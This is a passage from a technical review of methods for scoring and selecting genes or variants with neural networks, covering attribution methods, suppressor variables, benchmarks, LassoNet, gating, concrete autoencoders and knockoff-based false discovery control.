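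Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can score the same features differently in two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible patient, because the networks are wired differently. Integrated gradients cannot do this, because it uses only the gradients of the network's output with respect to its inputs.

Shapley values and integrated gradients no longer agree if the output requires both genes. Suppose the output is f = min(A, B), with activities of A = 1 and B = 3 and a baseline of zero. Shapley values again give each gene ½. Integrated gradients gives A all the credit and B none, because A is smaller than B along the whole straight path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective", but it is less subjective when a specific experiment is planned. The even split is the better guide for a laboratory planning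 to switch genes off, because switching off either one would eliminate the output. Integrated gradients is the better guide for a drug meant to raise the output, because boosting B alone would have no effect.

The baseline matters as much as the method. In the earlier example, either gene is enough to produce an output of 1. If the analyst's baseline is a typical healthy person in whom B is active and A is not, the output is 1 for both this person and the patient, so there is no difference to explain. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values then all give both genes zero. These scores are correct for that comparison, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which baseline the analyst used.

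### High scores for unrelated genes

A feature can also get a high score although it has no association with the disease by itself. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case with two measurements, which is easy to translate into biology. Let z be +1 in people with the disease and −1 in people without it. The reading for gene 1 is z plus a disturbance η, such as the effect of a blood sample degrading before anyone measured it. Gene 2 has nothing to do with the disease, so its reading is the disturbance alone:

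x₁ = z + η  and  x₂ = η

Gene 2 has no diagnostic value on its own, but a model that subtracts its value from gene 1's gets x₁ − x₂ = z, which gives a perfect diagnosis.

A patient with the disease (z = 1) and a badly degraded sample (η = −3) has readings of −2 for gene 1 and −3 for gene 2, so the model's output is −2 + 3 = 1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and SHAP under the independence assumption all score each gene as its weight times its reading when the baseline is zero, which is the average reading for both genes. Gene 1 therefore scores −2 and gene 2 scores +3, so the gene unrelated to the disease has the larger score. A stricter cut-off does not reliably help, since Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

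Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One measures how each feature varies with the model's output across patients. Gene 2 does not vary with z, so its score is zero. Methods like this use the statistics of the data as well as the model.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is associated with the outcome. This definition suits a search for drug targets, but a diagnostic test would also need gene 2. If η follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, gene 1 alone gives the right diagnosis only about 63% of the time.

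*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which SHAP, permutation importance and several other methods failed to reject suppressors, but cautions that it is hard to estimate how large the problem is in practice. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the tests to deep networks and 16 scoring methods, using small images with simple shapes hidden in a noisy background. The methods often located the shapes no better than random scores or a simple edge detector. The benchmark used only images, and it counts marking any suppressor pixel as important as an error, which a test developer might not. Still, gene measurements from the same sample share much technical noise, so suppressors are a realistic concern there too.

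### From patients to a list

Everything so far scores one patient at a time. To rank features for a whole population, analysts usually take the average size of the score over N patients:

Sⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the score of feature j in patient i. Ignoring the signs matters. If a gene raises the predicted risk by 0.5 in half the patients and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest, its signed scores average zero, while the formula gives 0.5. Averaging can also drop a gene like Alice's CXCR6 from the list. A gene that scores 5 in 1% of patients and 0 in everyone else averages 0.05, which puts it below a gene that scores 0.1 in everybody. Ranking by each gene's highest score would reverse their order.

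In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) studied splicing, the step in which a cell cuts some segments out of an RNA copy and joins the rest. They ranked the features within each sample, then tested whether a feature ranked higher in the samples of interest than in a random group of similar size. They also added up the scores of closely correlated features, which reduced 1,357 features to 781 groups, so that one signal's score would not be divided among several versions of it. The test gives the cut-off a statistical basis, but its p-values describe the scores of one trained network and do not limit the share of selected features that are unrelated to the biology.

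Jha and colleagues also point out that a baseline of zero can be biologically meaningless. One of their features is the length of an exon, a segment that can end up in the finished RNA, and no exon has a length of zero. They instead used exons that cells always keep as the baseline, so that the scores would show what distinguishes exons that cells keep only sometimes. Wang and colleagues found no consensus on how to choose a baseline for genomic data.

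Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, are unusually open about these choices. They trained networks to tell 1,814 people with schizophrenia from 7,325 controls in the Estonian Biobank, using 290,522 variants. They tried several baselines for integrated gradients and kept the one that gave the fewest false positives and the most true positives in preliminary analyses. It represents a genome that no real person has, with one copy of each of the two possible letters at every site. They pooled the scores over the people with schizophrenia only. Their strict cut-off kept the top 0.01% of scores, about 30 variants, and their relaxed one kept the top 0.05%, or 145, a choice they call "essentially arbitrary". After they combined the scores of ten networks, the strict cut-off left one region of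 the genome and the relaxed one left seven. Reporting only one of these results would have given a very different impression of what the network had found.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution. Its items include the baseline, the treatment of absent features, any pooling or thresholds, and the random seeds. They also cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical order. In their view, such disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and a definition of absence, because otherwise they measure different things. Following the checklist would let readers try other choices and see whether the list of important features changes, though it would not establish which choice is right.

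### Testing the scores with planted variants

Nobody knows the full set of variants that affect a real trait, so it is hard to tell whether a score works. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, planted variants of their own to get around this. They trained networks on more than half a million variants to predict the height of about 300,000 UK Biobank participants, adjusted for age and sex. They scored the variants with saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling gradients between the person and a set of baselines. They tried each method with and without SmoothGrad. Their baseline was the most common genotype at every variant, and they averaged the size of the scores over about 33,000 people held out of training.

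For the first test, they added 400 artificial variants designed to correlate with height in known ways. One hundred were additive, so each copy had the same effect, and 100 were dominant, so one copy had the full effect. Another 100 were recessive, so only people with two copies differed in height. The last 100 formed 50 interacting pairs, in which neither variant predicts height well without the other. Recall is the share of artificial variants that rank in the top 1%, or about the first 5,530 places. A random ranking would have an expected recall of 0.01.

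For the second test, they gave another network a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling the genotypes among participants. If D decoys and R real variants reach the top of the list, about D of the real ones are probably there by chance, so the estimated precision is 1 − D/R. For the third test, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its score across the ten networks by its mean score, then took the median of these ratios over all variants.

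The table shows recall for each type of planted variant, then precision, both at the top 1%, and finally variability across networks. Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT were within 0.01 of integrated gradients on every measure.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting | All planted | Precision | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
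| Saliency + SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary GWAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | – | – |

SmoothGrad raised recall by about 0.16 and precision by about 0.06 on average across the four methods. Recall rose by about 0.21 for three of them and hardly changed for saliency. Without smoothing, those three more elaborate methods found fewer planted variants than an ordinary GWAS did. Saliency, the crudest of the four, had the best combined score for recall, precision and stability.

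The dominant variants are the most informative part of the test. Saliency found 99 of them, while integrated gradients found only 39 in the same network. The network had evidently learned these effects, so integrated gradients missed them because of how it computes scores. This is possibly because it multiplies by the difference between a person's genotype and the baseline, which is zero for everyone with the most common genotype. The rarer letters of the planted variants had frequencies of 5% to 20%. At 5%, about 90% of people have the most common genotype, so the pooled score is low however strongly the network responds to the variant. SmoothGrad would reduce this effect because it adds noise to the genotypes, so they almost never match the baseline exactly.

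For the interacting pairs, every scoring method found about a fifth of the variants and the GWAS found none, which is the study's clearest advantage for deep networks. The scoring methods all found a similar share, so the network had probably not learned the other pairs, and scoring cannot recover patterns that the network has not learned.

A precision of 0.92 means that the top 1% held roughly 10,800 real variants and 900 decoys. It does not mean that 92% of the real variants affect height, because linkage disequilibrium can make a variant with no effect outscore the decoys and count as a success if it is near a causal one. The top 20% held a larger share of decoys, and its precision was only 0.24 to 0.36. A variability of 0.4 means that a variant with an average score of 10 typically scores about 4 higher or lower when the network is retrained.

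Planted variants can expose a scoring method that misses effects the network has learned, but they cannot show how well it would find the real causes of height. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their simulated variants may not capture linkage disequilibrium. A planted variant's importance score is not divided among correlated neighbours, so the problem of the two redundant genes hardly arises. The planted effects were also fairly strong, correlating with height at 0.018 to 0.070. A GWAS of about 250,000 people can detect correlations down to roughly 0.011, so perfect recall for additive variants was not a demanding test. The paper does not report how accurately the networks predicted height, so it is unclear whether they would be preferable to a simpler model.

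Yelmen and colleagues used real genotypes, which preserved the correlations between variants, and simulated only the disease. Because neighbouring variants are hard to tell apart, they counted a hit as correct if it lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a causal variant. Under these more realistic conditions, integrated gradients produced fewer false positives than logistic regression in most settings, but it also generally found fewer of the causal variants.

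## Building feature selection into the network

A network trained on 20,000 genes still needs all 20,000 measurements from every new patient, even if only ten genes score highly after training. With embedded selection, the network learns to discard inputs during training, so a clinic would only have to measure the genes that remain.

The most obvious method, applying the lasso's penalty to every weight that connects a gene to the first layer, works poorly in practice. In a network with 100 first-layer units, a gene is excluded only if all 100 of its weights are zero, and ordinary training rarely makes even one weight exactly zero. According to *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), someone still has to choose a cut-off after training.

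### LassoNet

In *LassoNet* (2019), Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues give each feature a single coefficient that decides whether the network can use it at all. The model adds a linear part to an ordinary deep network g:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ + g(x)

Training uses the measurements and the outcome, as the lasso does, and minimises

prediction error + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M |θⱼ| for every j and k

where Wⱼₖ is the weight from feature j to unit k in the first layer of g. The penalty is the lasso's. The constraint means that if θⱼ is zero, all of feature j's weights in the network must be zero too.

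The number M sets how much non-linearity the model allows. If M is zero, only the linear part remains and the method is the lasso. If M is very large, the constraint has no effect and the result is an ordinary network. The default is 10, so a gene with a linear coefficient of 0.05 can have network weights of up to 0.5. If a gene has an effect only in combination with another, its best linear coefficient would be zero, which would force its network weights to zero too. LassoNet can still use the gene by giving it a small linear coefficient, whose effect the rest of the network can cancel out.

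Training starts with all the features and a small λ, then gradually raises λ until no features are left. After each ordinary training step, a correction shrinks the linear coefficients, sets the smallest to exactly zero and trims the network weights to fit the constraint. Lemhadri and colleagues also tried starting with few features and adding more, but those models predicted worse on new data. The process produces a series of feature lists, from all the features down to none, with roughly the computation needed to train one network. The analyst can pick a list length that the laboratory can afford or use the data to choose one. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, sets aside 20% of the training data and uses the λ with the lowest error on it.

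In one demonstration, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to a housing dataset with 13 real features. The test error was lowest with 13 features, 12 of which were real. In another, they selected 50 of the 77 proteins measured in mouse brains. A network using those 50 assigned 95.8% of the samples to the correct group out of eight, compared with 99.0% for a network using all 77. An older method, HSIC-Lasso, did equally well. The mouse data had 1,080 samples, many more than the number of proteins, whereas genetic studies usually have many more features than samples. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) argues that with many features and few samples, LassoNet tends to select features that match the outcome only by coincidence.

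### Gates on the inputs

Another approach multiplies each input by a gate, a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). With stochastic gates, the computer draws the gates at random at every training step:

zⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + εⱼ))

Here εⱼ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and training adjusts μⱼ along with the network's weights. It minimises

average prediction error + λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ/σ)

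where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(μⱼ/σ) is the probability that gate j is at least partly open, so the sum is the expected number of features in use. Training cannot work on the actual number directly, because it jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no hint of which way to adjust μⱼ. The expected number changes smoothly.

Every μⱼ starts at 0.5. If σ is also 0.5, each gate is open 84% of the time, so with 20,000 genes the expected number of open gates is about 16,800. If a gene does little to reduce the error, the penalty pushes its μⱼ down, and at −1 the gate opens only about 2% of the time. The penalty depends on how many genes are in use and not on the size of their weights, so it doesn't shrink the weights of the genes it keeps, as the lasso does.

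After training, the analyst removes the noise and reads each gate's value. On simulated data, every gate settled at 0 or 1, which gives a definite list of features. When the signal is weak, training until the gates settle can overfit, so *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* recommends stopping early and keeping the features whose gates are above a cut-off such as 0.5. The length of the list depends on λ, so an analyst who wants 20 genes has to try several values. Earlier methods with random gates used noise with more extreme values, and the features they selected varied substantially between runs.

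*Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) describes a newer penalty based on gating each feature's first-layer weights. On six datasets, its stronger versions beat LassoNet at almost every list length, while its simplest version often did worse.

The layer in *CancelOut* multiplies each input by a gate, 1/(1 + e^(−wⱼ)), where wⱼ is a learned weight, and adds no random noise. The gates and the network are trained together to predict the outcome, with one extra loss term that rewards variation among the gate weights and another that penalises large ones. Because these gates never close completely, the method produces a ranking of inputs, and the analyst decides where to cut it. The ranking is hard to interpret, since a gate of 0.1 followed by a network weight of 10 has the same effect as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 1. The penalty on large gate weights also pushes wⱼ towards zero,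 where the gate is half open rather than closed.

### Genes that stand in for the rest

*Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* (Abid, Balin and Zou, 2019) introduces the concrete autoencoder, which selects features without using an outcome. It is designed to find k features from which a network can reconstruct all the others. The analyst chooses k in advance, and training minimises the difference between the reconstructed and actual measurements.

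The first layer has k units, each of which computes a weighted average of all the features. Within one unit, the weight of feature j is

mⱼ = exp((log αⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₗ exp((log αₗ + gₗ)/T)

where αⱼ is learned, gⱼ is random noise and T is called the temperature. At a high temperature each unit mixes many genes, while near zero almost all the weight falls on one. Training lowers T gradually from 10 to 0.01. When Abid and colleagues kept the temperature low throughout, the units settled at once on poor choices, and when they kept it high, the units never settled on single features. At the end, each unit keeps the feature with the largest α.

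Abid and colleagues tested the concrete autoencoder on 112,171 samples with 10,463 genes each. Other researchers had already chosen 943 of these as "landmark" genes, which laboratories can measure cheaply and use to estimate the rest. The autoencoder also selected 943 genes, only 90 of them landmarks, and its reconstruction error was about 3% lower. It matched the landmarks' error with about 750 genes, which could make the measurements about 20% cheaper. However, being selected does not show that a gene is biologically important. Two nearly separate sets of 943 genes reconstructed the data almost equally well because the expression levels of many genes rise and fall together. A disease gene that correlates with no other gene would be a poor choice for this method, since measuring it helps to reconstruct only itself. Abid and colleagues mention a version that predicts an outcome instead, which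 would be more suitable for finding disease genes.

Neither LassoNet nor the concrete autoencoder provides p-values, and both papers tell users to check the selected features with hypothesis tests or expert knowledge.

### A test with known answers

The best-controlled comparison of these methods is *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* by Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024). They created artificial datasets of 1,000 samples, in which a few features determined the outcome and the rest were irrelevant. They increased the total number of features in steps to 2,048 and recorded how well about 20 methods ranked the true ones. A method's score was the share of the true features that it ranked in its top p places, where p was the number of true features in the task.

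In the ring task, two features give a point's position in a square, and the outcome is positive if the point lies on a ring around the centre. Each feature is somewhat informative alone, since a point at the far left edge of the square cannot be on the ring. In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, the outcome is positive if exactly one of two features is above 0.5. Neither feature is informative alone, because the outcome is positive half the time whatever that feature's value. Two more tasks combined these patterns, and one also included two features whose sum affected the outcome. For the last task, Passemiers and colleagues simulated a network of causes and effects in which seven features caused the outcome and many others only correlated with it.

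The competitors included mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), a filter that selects features one at a time. At each step it picks the feature j with the highest value of

I(xⱼ; y) − (1/|S|) Σₛ I(xⱼ; xₛ)

where y is the outcome, S is the set of features selected so far, and I is a measure of association such as mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships. The first term rewards features that are informative about the outcome, and the second penalises those that resemble features already selected. TreeSHAP, another competitor, ranks features by their Shapley values in a random forest.

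The table shows the percentage of true features found, averaged over all dataset sizes. The last row is the expected score for a random ranking, which is well above zero because the averages include a trivial case with no decoys and several cases with only a few.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | 100 | 11 | 82 | 75 | 17 |
| Random forest | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 | 21 |
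| TreeSHAP | 100 | 40 | 82 | 78 | 29 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 | 14 |
| CancelOut | 34 | 61 | 38 | 56 | 17 |
| Concrete autoencoder | 20 | 23 | 19 | 26 | 2 |
| Saliency | 32 | 58 | 35 | 54 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients | 30 | 57 | 34 | 54 | 14 |
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | – |

On the ring task, mRMR and random forests found both features every time, even among 2,048, while saliency averaged 32%. The neural networks could hardly predict the outcome with more than 32 features. DeepPINK, a network that uses knockoffs to limit false discoveries, did little better than chance on this task.

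The ranking of the methods reversed on XOR. mRMR did no better than chance because no single feature predicts the outcome. Random forests also struggled, because a tree chooses one feature at a time, and splitting on either of the two true features alone leaves the mix of positive and negative outcomes unchanged. LassoNet's 82% is the average of perfect scores in all nine tests with up to 512 features and zeros in the two larger tests. A typical gene expression study has 20,000 features, so the zeros are probably a better indication of how LassoNet would perform there with 1,000 patients.

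No method did well on the causal graph. TreeSHAP did best, ranking two of the seven causal features (28.6%) in its top seven. Most of the others found one. This is unsurprising because all the methods search for features that predict the outcome, whether or not they cause it.

### Why the networks missed the signal

Passemiers and colleagues blame the way networks are trained, since even a tiny network can represent XOR exactly. When they trained an ordinary network only on decoys, 64 were enough for it to fit the 1,000 training samples by chance. A network trained on two true features and several hundred decoys can therefore fit the data in many ways, most of which depend little on the true pair. LassoNet did not fit the noise even with 2,048 decoys, probably because it uses held-out data to choose how many features to keep.

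Arithmetic supports this explanation. The 2,048 features form about 2.1 million pairs, and a computer could check the XOR rule on each. The true pair would classify all 1,000 samples correctly, while a wrong pair would get about half of them right. So the data contained enough information to identify the true pair, at least for someone who knew which rule to look for. Passemiers and colleagues spent up to 12 hours per dataset searching for better network settings, but the AUROC was still only about 0.57 on the ring and XOR tasks.

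The test was deliberately hard, and it may make networks look worse than they are. The standard network had only two hidden layers of 16 units, and the concrete autoencoder trained for 30 passes through the data, which may have been too few. Real biology also seldom looks like XOR, and Passemiers and colleagues themselves expect most real relationships to be partly additive, so that each feature has some effect alone. The test used a thousand samples, which is a lot for a cancer study but few for a biobank. With about 300,000 people, the networks in Reynolds and Pan's planted-variant test did find some of the interacting variants. In other ways the test was easy. In four of the five tasks the features were independent, so no method had to choose between correlated neighbours, and the ring and XOR rules had no noise.

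Passemiers and colleagues also ran the methods on 11 real datasets, including images, speech and molecular data. The true features in these datasets are unknown, so they measured how well a random forest predicted the outcome from the selected ones. Among the selection methods, random forests had the best average rank and LassoNet came second. mRMR was near the bottom, partly because it received the lowest rank on two datasets where it had not finished after three days. The rankings exaggerate the differences between methods. On the mouse protein data, all but one scored at least 0.998 out of 1.

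### Larger simulations and filter scores

*A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared CancelOut and two newer embedded methods, EAR-FS and GRACES, with five methods that score a network after training. Its simulations were closer in size to real studies, with 26,000 genes or 350,000 genetic variants and up to 5,000 samples. Between 20 and 500 of the simulated features affected the outcome. The benchmark also included real data from cancer and Alzheimer's studies.

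EAR-FS and GRACES performed best. EAR-FS gates its inputs much as CancelOut does, but its penalty pushes the gates away from 0.5, towards open or closed. GRACES links similar patients in a graph, trains a network on it, and adds one feature at a time, retraining after each. It chooses each feature by combining the network's gradients with an ordinary gene-by-gene test. Meng and colleagues found GRACES more robust than EAR-FS but much slower. They concluded that scores computed after training are more useful for auditing a model than for selecting features. Three of the five scoring methods required too much computation to run on the genetic variants.

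The lasso, the classical method in the simulations, stayed competitive when few features mattered and their effects were close to linear. Random forests, mRMR and LassoNet, the strongest methods in the 2024 benchmark, were not included in the comparisons, so it is unclear whether EAR-FS and GRACES would beat them.

Much of the same team then built a method that starts from filters. In *MAFS* (2026), Sun, Meng and Wen first score every feature with three filters, each sensitive to a different kind of association. Each set of scores becomes the starting point for one "attention head", a small network that learns a weight for every feature and multiplies the inputs by those weights. Each head minimises

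prediction error + λ Σⱼ τⱼ |αⱼ|

where αⱼ is the weight of feature j, and τⱼ is larger for features to which the filter gave a low score. A feature that looks unpromising alone can still get a large weight, but it has to reduce the error by more. MAFS then pools the top features from all the heads, and a tree-based model ranks them again. The analyst decides how many to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated samples with 100,000 continuous features, 40 of which affected the outcome. The table shows the share of those 40 that each method included in its top 2,000 features and in its top 100, averaged over the different types of effect. The last column gives the computing time in minutes, including the search for good settings.

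| Method | Top 2,000 | Top 100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAFS | 0.81 | 0.48 | 118 |
| GRACES | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1,570 |
| EAR-FS | 0.49 | 0.10 | 29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.03 | 13 |
| CancelOut | 0.05 | 0.00 | 20 |

MAFS clearly improves on the other networks, but a laboratory would still find these lists hard to use. The top 100 features included about 19 of the 40 true ones (a share of 0.48), so about 81 were false. The top 2,000 included about 32 true features, so more than 98% of that list was false. In a real study, researchers would not know how many of the selected features were false, because MAFS does not estimate an error rate.

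MAFS led narrowly on linear effects, finding 86% of the true features against 84% for GRACES. On logarithmic effects, it found all of them, against 25% for GRACES. It found 56% of the interacting features, against 43% for GRACES and 37% for EAR-FS. These interactions are easier to detect than XOR because the simulated effect of each pair was cos(x) × exp(z). Averaging over one feature leaves an effect of the other, so a filter might detect either one alone.

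It is hard to say how much the attention heads contribute. EAR-FS consistently improved when Sun and colleagues started it from filter scores and changed nothing else. All four competitors were deep-learning methods, so the results do not show how well the three filters and a tree model would have done without attention heads. The advantage on real data was small. With 20 genes, MAFS reached an AUROC of 0.922 on a colon cancer dataset, compared with 0.896 for GRACES. The six cancer datasets had 62 to 187 patients each, so a gap of that size could be due to a handful of patients.

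### When a network is worth the trouble

For most gene lists, a random forest or a lasso is a better starting point than a neural network. On the 11 real datasets, a random forest took 11 seconds on average and LassoNet took nearly two hours. Two hours is short compared with a year of laboratory work, so the false leads a network may add to the list are a more serious drawback than its running time.

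That risk can be worth taking if researchers have good reason to expect genes that matter only in combination, and enough samples to find them. LassoNet's results suggest that 1,000 samples can be enough for a few hundred candidate features, at least when the signal is as clean as in the XOR task. But a gene-by-gene filter misses genes that matter only in combination, so the candidates have to come from another source, such as a biological pathway that researchers already suspect.

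An easy check is to compare the network's predictions with those of a lasso and a random forest on held-out patients. If the network predicts no better than they do, there is little reason to think it has found a combination of features that they missed.

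## Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

When every gene has a valid p-value, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can turn the p-values into a list with a known FDR. Deep networks don't produce p-values, and nobody knows how much an irrelevant gene's importance score varies by chance in a trained network, so we can't say how high a score must be to count as evidence. Even ordinary logistic regression can produce very small p-values too often when there are many features. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated it with 500 people and 200 features and tracked the p-value of one feature that had no effect. The p-value fell below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3% of simulations, depending on the setting, when it should have done so in only 0.1%.

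Knockoffs let an analyst estimate the rate of false discoveries without p-values. The analyst makes a synthetic copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no further information about the outcome, then trains the model on the originals and copies together. The copies serve as a control group: if many of them get high scores, many of the originals with similar scores probably got them by chance too.

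### What counts as a false discovery

Candès and colleagues call feature j null if it adds nothing to what the other features already tell about the outcome:

P(outcome | all features) = P(outcome | all features except j)

A false discovery is a selected feature that is null, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. A variant that only correlates with a causal neighbour is null if the neighbour is also in the data, but a GWAS would report both because it tests variants one at a time. In the XOR task from the previous section, neither feature predicts the outcome alone, but neither is null, because each matters once the other is known. This definition therefore suits a network that detects combinations of features.

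It also has consequences that a biologist might not expect. The suppressor gene, whose reading reflected only how badly the blood sample had degraded, counts as a true discovery because it helps to correct the other gene's reading. If two variants are perfectly correlated, both are null even if one of them causes the disease, because neither adds information about the disease once the other is known.

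### Making the copies

Knockoffs have to meet two conditions:

1. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Once the real features are known, the knockoffs say nothing about the outcome. This holds automatically if the analyst makes them without looking at the outcome.

Shuffled decoys like Reynolds and Pan's do not meet the first condition, so a non-causal variant next to a causal one can outscore its decoy. A knockoff of the non-causal variant correlates with the causal neighbour exactly as strongly as the variant does, so the correlation inflates both scores equally.

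If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the recipe is short. The knockoff of feature j has the same covariance with every other feature as feature j does, and its covariance with feature j itself is

variance of feature j − sⱼ

where the analyst chooses sⱼ. A larger sⱼ makes the knockoff less like its original, so a model can tell them apart more easily. Correlated features limit how large it can be. For two genes on a common scale with a correlation of 0.9, and the same s for both, s can be at most 0.2, so each knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with its own gene. If the genes have a correlation of 0.99, that figure rises to 0.98, and a model will have little reason to prefer the gene to its copy. The error rate still holds, but the analyst will miss real findings.

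For other distributions, the analyst can draw the knockoffs one at a time, each from the distribution of its feature given all the other features and the knockoffs drawn so far. This method is exact in theory, but it requires knowing those conditional distributions, and Candès and colleagues worked with approximations.

### The threshold rule

After training, every feature has an importance score Zⱼ, and its knockoff has a score Z̃ⱼ. The statistic is the difference:

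Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ

Almost any importance measure will do, provided that swapping a feature with its knockoff would simply swap their scores. If a feature is null, nothing in the data distinguishes it from its knockoff, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with Wⱼ below −t is therefore a fair, slightly pessimistic estimate of how many null features have Wⱼ above t. For a target FDR of q, the rule finds the smallest t for which

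(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t.

Suppose the target is 0.2 and, at a threshold of t = 0.5, 15 features score above t and 2 score below −t. The ratio is (1 + 2)/15 = 0.2, which meets the target. Lowering t to 0.4 adds three features above t and one below −t, and the new ratio, (1 + 3)/18 = 0.22, exceeds the target. If no lower threshold meets the target either, the analyst reports the 15 features and should expect two or three of them to be false.

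Candès and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the FDR at or below q for any number of patients and features, and for any relationship between the features and the outcome. The proof relies only on the coin-flip property of the null features, so it applies to a deep network as well as to the lasso. Reanalysing a British study of Crohn's disease with knockoffs, they made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

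The 1 in the numerator matters most for short lists. If no feature in a dataset matters, the feature with the largest difference in either direction still has a positive Wⱼ half the time. Without the added 1, the ratio for that feature alone would be 0/1 = 0, and the rule would select it. The FDR would then be at least 50%, whatever the target. The version without the 1 controls a modified FDR, which adds 1/q to the length of the list before dividing. This addition barely changes the rate for a list of 200 genes, but it lowers the rate for a list of three so much that the list looks much safer than it is.

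The added 1 sets a minimum length for the list of selected features. Even if no feature falls below −t, a list of R features has a ratio of 1/R, so R must be at least 1/q, which is five features at a target of 0.2, ten at 0.1 and 20 at 0.05. If a disease has only six detectable genes and the target is 0.1, the rule must return either nothing or a list with at least four false entries. Small chance variations in the data or in the random draw of the knockoffs can then determine which of the two it returns. *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure* (Roquero Gimenez and Zou, 2018) describes settings in which the procedure selected many features in half the experiments and none in the other half.

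### Several knockoffs per feature

Their remedy is to give each feature κ knockoffs instead of one. A null feature and its κ knockoffs are all equally likely to get the highest score, so among null features a knockoff comes top κ times for every time the original does. The analyst can therefore divide the number of knockoff wins by κ, and the added 1 shrinks along with it:

(1 + number of features where a knockoff wins by at least t) / (κ × number where the original wins by at least t) ≤ q

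The margin t is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. With κ knockoffs per feature instead of one, the minimum length of the list falls from 1/q to 1/(κq), rounded up, where q is the target false discovery rate. With five knockoffs, the minimum is one feature at a target of 0.2, two at 0.1 and four at 0.05.

The κ knockoffs must be drawn jointly, so that each is interchangeable with the original feature and with the other knockoffs. Roquero Gimenez and Zou warn that running the ordinary procedure several times instead and keeping only the recurring features breaks the symmetry the proof relies on and does not control the FDR.

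### DeepPINK

The guarantee limits false discoveries but doesn't ensure that a method will find many true ones. The share of the relevant features that a method finds is called its power. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, first fed the features and their knockoffs into an ordinary deep network, which kept the FDR low but also had low power. In one simulation with 1,000 samples and 200 features, the network found none of the ten relevant ones.

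In DeepPINK, each feature first meets its own knockoff in a paired input layer. Unit j of this layer computes

uⱼ = zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ

where xⱼ is the feature, x̃ⱼ its knockoff, and zⱼ and z̃ⱼ are weights that start out equal. The rest of the network receives only uⱼ, so it cannot use the feature in one way and the knockoff in another. During training, the two weights compete. The statistic is

Wⱼ = wⱼ² (zⱼ² − z̃ⱼ²)

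where wⱼ comes from multiplying together the weights of all the later layers and measures how much the network relies on unit j. The sign of Wⱼ depends only on whether the feature has beaten its knockoff, and its size also depends on how the feature compares with all the others. Multiplying the weights ignores the nonlinear steps between the layers, so wⱼ is a rough measure of importance. That can cost power, but it does not affect the error rate, because wⱼ is the same for the feature and its knockoff.

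Lu and colleagues compared DeepPINK with other importance measures, using knockoffs and a target FDR of 0.2 for all of them. The table shows each measure's power with 1,000 samples and 3,000 features. In the linear simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of 30 features plus noise. In the cubic simulation, it is half the cube of a weighted sum of ten features, plus noise.

| Method | Linear | Cubic |
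|---|---|---|
| DeepPINK | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary network | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 0.65 | 0.17 |

The FDR was below 0.2 for every method in the table. However, these simulations suit DeepPINK because the features were normally distributed, matching the assumption behind its knockoffs, and the outcome always rose with the weighted sum, so every relevant feature was informative on its own. On the ring task in the previous section, where the relationship is more complex, DeepPINK did little better than chance.

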